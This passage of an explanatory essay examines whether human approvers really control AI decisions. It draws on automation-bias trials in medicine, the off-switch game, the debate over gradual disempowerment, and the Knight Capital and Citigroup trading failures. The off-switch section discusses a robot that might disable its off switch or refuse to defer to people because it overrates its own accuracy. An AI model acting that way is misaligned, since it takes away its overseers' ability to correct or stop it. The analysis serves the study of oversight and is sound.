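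Half the students had an easy version of the task, with little overlap, and half had a hard one. Every student did 100 trials with a strong system, which classified 87% of items correctly, and 100 with a weak one, which classified 69% correctly. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice. Students gained a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

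The second experiment gave 30 other students the hard version and two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One system weighted mistakes the same way as the students' scoring. The other weighted missed defects so heavily that it flagged 65% of the intact items as defective.

| Student | System | Predicted causal share | Measured causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
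| Hard task | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard task | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy task | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy task | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Hard task, second experiment | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Hard task, second experiment | Strong, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between the predicted and measured averages was 0.98. The measured share therefore rises and falls with the prediction, but the two can still differ, and in one situation they were far apart. For students who had the hard task and a strong system with the same priorities, the predicted share was 12%, but the measured share was 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second.

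Douer and Meyer found that these students overestimated their own ability and gave the system too little weight. In the first experiment, they performed worse with the system than the system did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made nearly the opposite mistake, putting less effort into their work when they had a better AI. A hospital that installs an excellent tool may therefore have to worry both about doctors who stop thinking and about doctors who interfere too much.

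The students also rated how much they had contributed. The correlation between their average ratings and the measured shares was 0.943, so on the whole they had a good sense of their own influence. But their ratings depended mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on what they had contributed. A manager who asks reviewers how responsible they feel may learn more about their opinion of the tool than about their work.

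The participants, mostly engineering students, found out after every trial whether they had been right. Doctors get much less feedback. A doctor who never hears what happened to a discharged patient has less chance to learn when to trust the tool, and may misjudge their influence more than the students did.

### When a right to refuse is worth having

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates when it is better to let a person stop a machine. The paper is about whether a robot would have reason not to disable its off switch, but the same arithmetic applies to a hospital deciding whether to require a doctor's signature.

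In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. It considers an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the judge allows every good action and stops every bad one. If the judge errs in a fraction q of cases, deferring is worth

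6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q.

Asking an approver who errs 10% of the time still raises the value to 5. At an error rate of 40%, the value falls back to 2, so asking adds nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting without asking or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the robot information about U. Someone who presses the switch at random provides no information, so deferring to them cannot beat the better of the other two options. In the example, deferring to a coin toss is worth 1.

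The approver has to be more accurate as the system improves. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting immediately is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10q, so deferring is better only if the judge errs less than 5% of the time. The judge who errs 10% of the time greatly helped the first robot but makes the second one's results worse. The hospital's tool is also right 95% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, requiring a doctor's approval improves the results only if the doctor's final decisions are wrong less than 5% of the time.

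Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has quite good information about what it should do and the toddler cannot recognise a fault in its driving.

Most approvers fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge, and their mistakes may depend on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 5, they err about 12% of the time when U is 10 or −10, but about 38% of the time when it is 2.5 or −2.5. A hospital whose doctors erred this way would get more from their signatures if it required them only for the patients with most at stake. It would first have to identify those patients, and the doctor or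 the tool might get that wrong.

All of this depends on the system having a realistic view of its own accuracy. Suppose a robot estimates that its action is good with probability 0.95, when the true figure is 0.6. It will refuse to defer to the judge who errs 10% of the time, and get 2 instead of 5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a robot that receives signals from the person about their preferences. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. A hospital can also be overconfident in the system, for instance if it stops requiring the signature because of a vendor's accuracy figure that came from different patients.

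### Is a shrinking human share a loss of control?

Douer and Meyer's model and the off-switch game both imply that people with good judgment should defer more as AI improves. A doctor who defers in this way may end up with almost no causal share in the outcome, and writers disagree about whether that means losing control.

On one view, what matters is whether decisions are good for people or are what they would have wanted. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. It argues that an AI that shares people's aims might increase their effective control over their situation, and that refusing to hand decisions to it could be "a grave mistake". A patient who picks a good surgeon and leaves the operation to her has not lost control of his health in any way he should regret. *Who's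 in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, agrees that deference is not a problem in itself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many sensible deferrals can add up to a loss that nobody chose. Institutions serve people reasonably well today, it argues, because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to do the work. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and the paper cites them as governments that can become less responsive as a result.

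If AI takes over most of the work, this second source of influence weakens, and the first may weaken with it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that give AI more authority. The winning firms can then use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to reverse. In this way, the economy or the state as a whole can drift away from what people want even if no AI seeks power and each one does what its user asked.

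This could happen on a small scale at the hospital. Suppose its doctors would be wrong in 2% of cases, so requiring their approval improves on a tool that is wrong in 5%. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills once they think AI will take over a task. If the hospital cuts back on training and its doctors' error rate rises to 6%, requiring their approval will make the results worse, and it will be sensible to stop. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but there may then be nobody left who can tell whether the tool was measuring the right thing, for example whether a patient who never returned was well.

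*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that the argument is convincing only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from people's, or if a few people gain power over the rest. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who are people. The essay's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it does little to reassure a patient or a doctor, who has lost influence whether it went to a machine or to the hospital's owners.

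The reply also assumes that owners and officials will keep real control if they keep legal control. But the British monarch still gives assent to every act of Parliament without deciding what the acts contain. The example is imperfect because kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, not only by delegating it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly raises the possibility that people in general could keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence.

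Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out resistance, conflict and people's ability to organise. In the hospital's case, doctors might strike over lost training, or patients might refuse to use a hospital where nobody reads their files. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that pressure from one part of society weakens resistance in the others. Neither side measures how strong these forces are, so it is hard to say which are stronger.

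*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people can wait and deal with the problem as it appears, because a slow process gives them time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. That seems right as long as they can still notice the problem and act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that permanent disempowerment requires both losing influence and never again having a realistic way to restore it, and that dependence on AI need not lead there. By this standard, a doctor with a tiny causal share has not lost control for good if the hospital can still discover that deferring to the AI no longer helps and go back to relying on doctors.

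The hospital could protect that ability by asking doctors to judge a random 50 of the 1,000 files before they see the tool's recommendation. At ten minutes a file, this would take a little over eight hours. The doctors would get regular practice, and the hospital would see where they disagree with the tool and could follow up those cases to learn who tends to be right. But a competing hospital could save money by skipping this check. Laws requiring human oversight could remove that advantage, though Kulveit and colleagues expect such laws to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting around it.

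## Whether the approver can tell when the AI is wrong: evidence from clinical decision support

To control the results, an approver must be able to tell which recommendations to refuse, as well as being free to refuse them. In the invented hospital, the doctor must be able to tell the tool's 50 wrong recommendations from the other 950 well enough to refuse most of the wrong ones and accept most of the right ones. This knowledge condition is close to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

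Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for people to make an AI system safer. They can take over when it fails, catch its errors, or reach "synergy", where the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Some of the best evidence on catching errors comes from clinical decision support (software that advises doctors about diagnosis or treatment), because researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it.

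### Why rare errors are hard to find

Suppose the hospital's doctor becomes suspicious of 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. The doctor then suspects 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 right ones, so fewer than a third of the suspicions are correct. If the doctor refuses all 135, errors rise from 50 to 105, because the doctor still accepts 10 wrong recommendations and now refuses 95 right ones.

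The cause is the base rate, which is how often the tool is wrong. If a better tool makes only five mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, the same doctor suspects four wrong recommendations and about 100 right ones, so only one suspicion in 26 is correct. A doctor who catches 80% of the mistakes reduces total errors only if they refuse less than about 4% of the first tool's right recommendations, or 0.4% of the second's. The doctor could reread suspicious files instead of refusing them, but rereading the first tool's 135 files at ten minutes each would take more than 22 hours.

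People are also worse at spotting things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching for a target on a screen missed 7% of targets when half the screens contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Breast screening resembles the 1% condition. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no signs of cancer.

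A second look helps only if the doctor has information that does not come from the tool or the data it used. If the tool recommends discharge because the record leaves out that the patient fell yesterday, a doctor who reads only that record will probably agree, but one who talks to the patient may find out about the fall.

Breast screening also shows how little feedback doctors may get on their mistakes. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that about 1.55 in every 1,000 women who had AI-supported screening in a Swedish trial later had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would have about eight patients who later had an interval cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues,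 in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier research in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous scan. The radiologist could therefore learn from about two clear misses a year, and might wait up to two years to hear about them.

### Automation bias and dismissed alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the system did not flag.

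An experiment published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how strongly wrong advice affects radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

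| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have had little reason to prefer experienced staff. Accuracy differed widely between the groups when the suggestions were wrong, though even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

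These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. The researchers invented the suggestions and, after the first ten, made 30% of them wrong. They also compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap may come from the right advice helping radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without advice. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below that level.

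People may respond similarly to bad advice from a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment, led by Susanne Gaube, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. If that is typical, replacing a hospital's AI tool with a junior doctor who writes the recommendations would not solve the problem.

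Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right. Many prescribing systems warn about dangerous drug combinations or doses, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. But a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Karen Nanji and colleagues, which found that clinicians overrode about half the alerts, judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

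*Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid. If only one alert in 20 matters, a doctor who dismisses them all will be right 95% of the time but miss every dangerous prescription. This doctor constantly overrides the computer, but is no better at telling good advice from bad than one who accepts everything.

### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors now also get advice from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This advice can be fluent and plausible even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations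 from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

Doctors who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases had errors in the recommendations, so if the correct advice worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large as these averages suggest.

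Use of the AI was optional in this trial, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Many of the doctors must have resisted at least some of the bad advice, because their scores would otherwise have been much lower. The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, since every participant had received it.

A system that is rarely wrong can do little harm even if doctors seldom catch its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. This is reassuring for patients, but it is weaker evidence that the pathologists can catch errors. In some of the 120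 readings, the case may have been so hard that the pathologist would have been wrong without the AI, and such readings would not count as harm from it.

Doctors may also rely less on AI in a busy clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. A computer did little better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not separately compare notes from cases where the chatbot was wrong, so the result does not show whether the doctors recognised the chatbot's mistakes.

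### Do reasons, citations and confidence scores help?

The US regulator's test for clinical software depends partly on whether doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Showing doctors the AI's reasons restores their control only if they can tell the reasons for wrong recommendations from the reasons for right ones. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

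*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations, which highlight what influenced the AI, did not remove the effect.

Written reasoning looks more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone.

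Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses give this only limited support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time, whether it came with step-by-step reasoning or with little or no explanation. With the ranked list, they followed the top suggestion 80% of the time.

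Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it gave a diagnosis alone. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this restriction excludes many of the cases where AI support made the most difference.

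Citations can mislead doctors in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

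When doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support the AI. If one did, they kept it only 34.8% of the time, giving up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that citations are useful most of the time but dangerous when they appear to support a wrong answer.

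All the doctors in this study committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It may have done so here, although Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, but some over-reliance clearly remained.

A confidence score can give a doctor a hint about where to look for errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and a confidence rating with a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

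The ratings in this trial came from three language models of different families, not from ChatGPT itself. They therefore gave the doctor some independent evidence, which a system's confidence in its own answer may not provide. But the doctor was relying on other AI systems to find the errors. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor will see a green light next to a wrong recommendation and may be less likely to question it than with no light.

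Reasons and scores can therefore improve decisions, but they give the doctor control only to the extent that the doctor can check them. A doctor who opens a cited guideline can use independent knowledge to notice that it concerns a different disease, but one who only sees that a citation exists is still relying on the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check, so the doctor's workload matters too.

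### Loss of skill

A doctor's ability to catch errors may depend on how often the doctor works without AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The doctor still has to notice growths that the AI misses, although this isn't approving a recommendation in the usual sense. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The AI was on for some days and off for others.

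Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors or different patients might explain some of the decline, although Budzyń and colleagues still found one after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

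Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate changed significantly from before to after, though some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations after the AI period.

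Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last period, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. AI might therefore make doctors less attentive while they are regularly using it, without permanently damaging their skill. If so, a hospital whose system breaks down for a month has less to worry about than one that relies on doctors to check the system every day, because doctors who check it daily never get the break from AI that may restore their attention.

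The Polish figures also show how measuring the doctor and AI together can hide a decline in the doctor's own performance. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations without AI and 25.3% with it, so comparing only the later figures makes the AI appear to have helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar effect might explain part of the benefit of AI in randomised trials. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes an analysis of 28 such trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20%.

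### Doctors and AI together

If approvers could reliably tell when the AI was wrong, a person with AI should do better than the AI alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision. People with AI tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

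Later medical trials fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it.

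*AI Consilium* describes two more recent randomised trials with better results for the doctors. In one, by Goh and colleagues (2025), doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors diagnosed patients more accurately with AI, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Neither trial established that a doctor with AI was better than the AI alone.

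The counts that Chanda and colleagues give show where the dermatologists went wrong. The 46 doctors made 736 decisions in total.

| Who answered | Wrong answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 128 | 82.6% |
| The AI alone | 92 | 87.5% |

The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. In most of these 67, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and stuck to it. In another 44 cases, the doctor and the AI both started with a wrong answer and none of the doctors found the right one, so an approver adds little protection against mistakes they would have made themselves.

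Doctors treating real patients can know things the AI doesn't. The dermatologists answered exam-style questions, so they had the same facts as the AI, but a doctor in a hospital can examine the patient, notice that he is confused, or ask whether he has been taking his pills. Experiments that start with a finished case summary also leave out the doctor's work of collecting the facts in it.

This is a strong objection to using such experiments to argue for removing doctors. But doctors who have extra information must still judge when it should outweigh the AI's recommendation. A doctor who notices that a patient seems confused, for example, has to judge whether the tool's score already reflects that confusion. Doctors' information advantage may also shrink as hospitals give AI systems access to more notes, images and conversations. A fair test would let doctors see real patients and compare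 their final decisions with what the AI would have decided alone.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In a Swedish trial, AI both advised radiologists and determined how many of them looked at each mammogram. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

In the AI-supported procedure described by Lång and colleagues, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For the riskiest 30% of scans, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists turned on these marks only after reading the scan without them.

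The radiologists then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to recall her unless the AI's finding was an obvious false positive. The results below come from Gommers and colleagues and from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
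|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result met the standard the researchers had set in advance for showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse.

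One reason for this success may be that the AI helped with the problem of rare errors. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a risk score of 10. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women and 90% of them are in the top tenth, that group has about 54 cancers per 1,000 women, and the rest have fewer than one per 1,000. A second radiologist is therefore far more likely to find a cancer when reading a scan from the top tenth.

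The radiologists had the authority to decide every recall, and no woman's result depended on the AI alone. They also had information the AI lacked: if a woman reported a lump, they could recall her unless her scan looked safely normal. But the AI's score determined which women got a second reader. If a cancer looked harmless to both the AI and the first radiologist, nobody else would normally examine the scan, whereas under standard double reading a second radiologist would have had a chance to spot it.

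The people who designed the procedure had a good deal of control over the programme as a whole. They could have sent scans that scored 9 to two radiologists as well, which would have given another tenth of women a second reading but saved less work.

The researchers also tried to influence the radiologists' judgment. ITN (2025), a trade publication on medical imaging, quotes them as saying that they showed radiologists the AI's risk information "to introduce a beneficial bias". They hoped that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate, since a radiologist should be more suspicious of a scan from a group with more cancer. But because radiologists saw the risk information, the first reading was not fully independent of the AI, even though the marks were hidden.

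The instruction to recall the riskiest 1% went further, because it made recall the default and a radiologist needed a clear reason to send a woman home. The radiologist still had to act before anything happened, so this was not a veto window. About 530 women would have been in this group, compared with 1,110 recalls in total. A radiologist might also hesitate to clear such a scan for fear of a lawsuit, a concern researchers have studied with mock juries.

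The trial is strong evidence that this combination of radiologists, AI and procedure finds more cancers with less work, but much weaker evidence about how well radiologists can tell when the AI is wrong. It did not test the AI alone, and it changed the number of readers, the risk information, the marks and the recall instructions together, so the results don't show how much the radiologists contributed to the improvement.

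A screening programme could learn more by recording each radiologist's opinion before and after the AI's marks appear. This would show how often the marks helped the radiologist find a cancer they had missed, and how often they led to a needless recall. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologist miss on low-risk scans would be harder to find. The programme could send a random sample of those scans to a second radiologist, but they contain fewer than one detectable cancer per 1,000, so it might need tens of thousands of extra readings to find more than a few missed cancers.

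## Control when there is no time to approve: trading algorithms and AI agents

The doctors in these studies usually had time to think before anything happened to a patient. People who supervise a trading algorithm often don't, because it may complete thousands of trades while they are still working out what has gone wrong. Their ability to stop the system counts as control only if they can notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm is done.

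Call the time that each of these steps takes D, U and A, and let H be the time the harm takes to run its course. The supervisor can prevent some of the harm only if

D + U + A < H.

If the harm builds up at a steady rate, the share that the supervisor prevents is 1 − (D + U + A)/H. If a faulty program would lose $60 million over an hour, and its supervisor needs 5 minutes to notice the problem, 20 to understand it and 5 to switch the program off, the supervisor saves half the money. If the program would lose the same amount in ten minutes, the supervisor saves none of it, because the money is gone before they understand the problem.

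A queue has a similar effect. In the invented hospital, a doctor has thirty minutes to veto a discharge and needs ten minutes to read each file. If forty discharges fall due together, the doctor can check only three of the files, so the right to veto the other 37 is of little use.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, found that a fault in one program cost the firm more than $460 million in a morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

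The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the programme started, seven servers handled its orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders.

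In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

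Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts once trading began. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large ones came from. The monitoring tool relied entirely on people. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits traders were supposed to observe, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders.

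The engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The SEC found that this made the fault worse, because new customer orders on those servers then also set off Power Peg.

Disconnecting the router would have required much less understanding than repairing it. Someone only had to know that it was badly malfunctioning, which senior staff could see from the start. But disconnecting also means failing customers whose orders are still waiting, and people may hesitate to do that without a rule that supports the decision. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

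Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If connected, the limit could have stopped the trading without anyone having to step in. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

Having a person approve every trade was never a realistic alternative. At one second each, 4 million approvals would have taken 46 days without a break.

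### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a Citigroup trader in London had time to catch a mistake before it reached the market, but approved it twice. Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, gives a minute-by-minute account in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of financial firms, published its own *Final Notice* (2024).

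The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. This created 349 orders worth $444 billion. One field on the screen would normally have exposed the error, but its data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 instead of the real price of about $7,684. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader checked only this one.

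At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft ones with one click, much as doctors dismiss most prescribing alerts. Spending five seconds on each warning would have taken about an hour. The most useful warning, about the basket's total value, contained only a notice that the system lacked the market data to calculate it.

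A second box then showed the value of the orders that remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA sets out what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
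| Reached the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Both regulators say the electronic trading system generated erroneous orders worth $196 billion. According to the FCA, $189 billion of these went to the algorithm after the system rejected seven of the orders.

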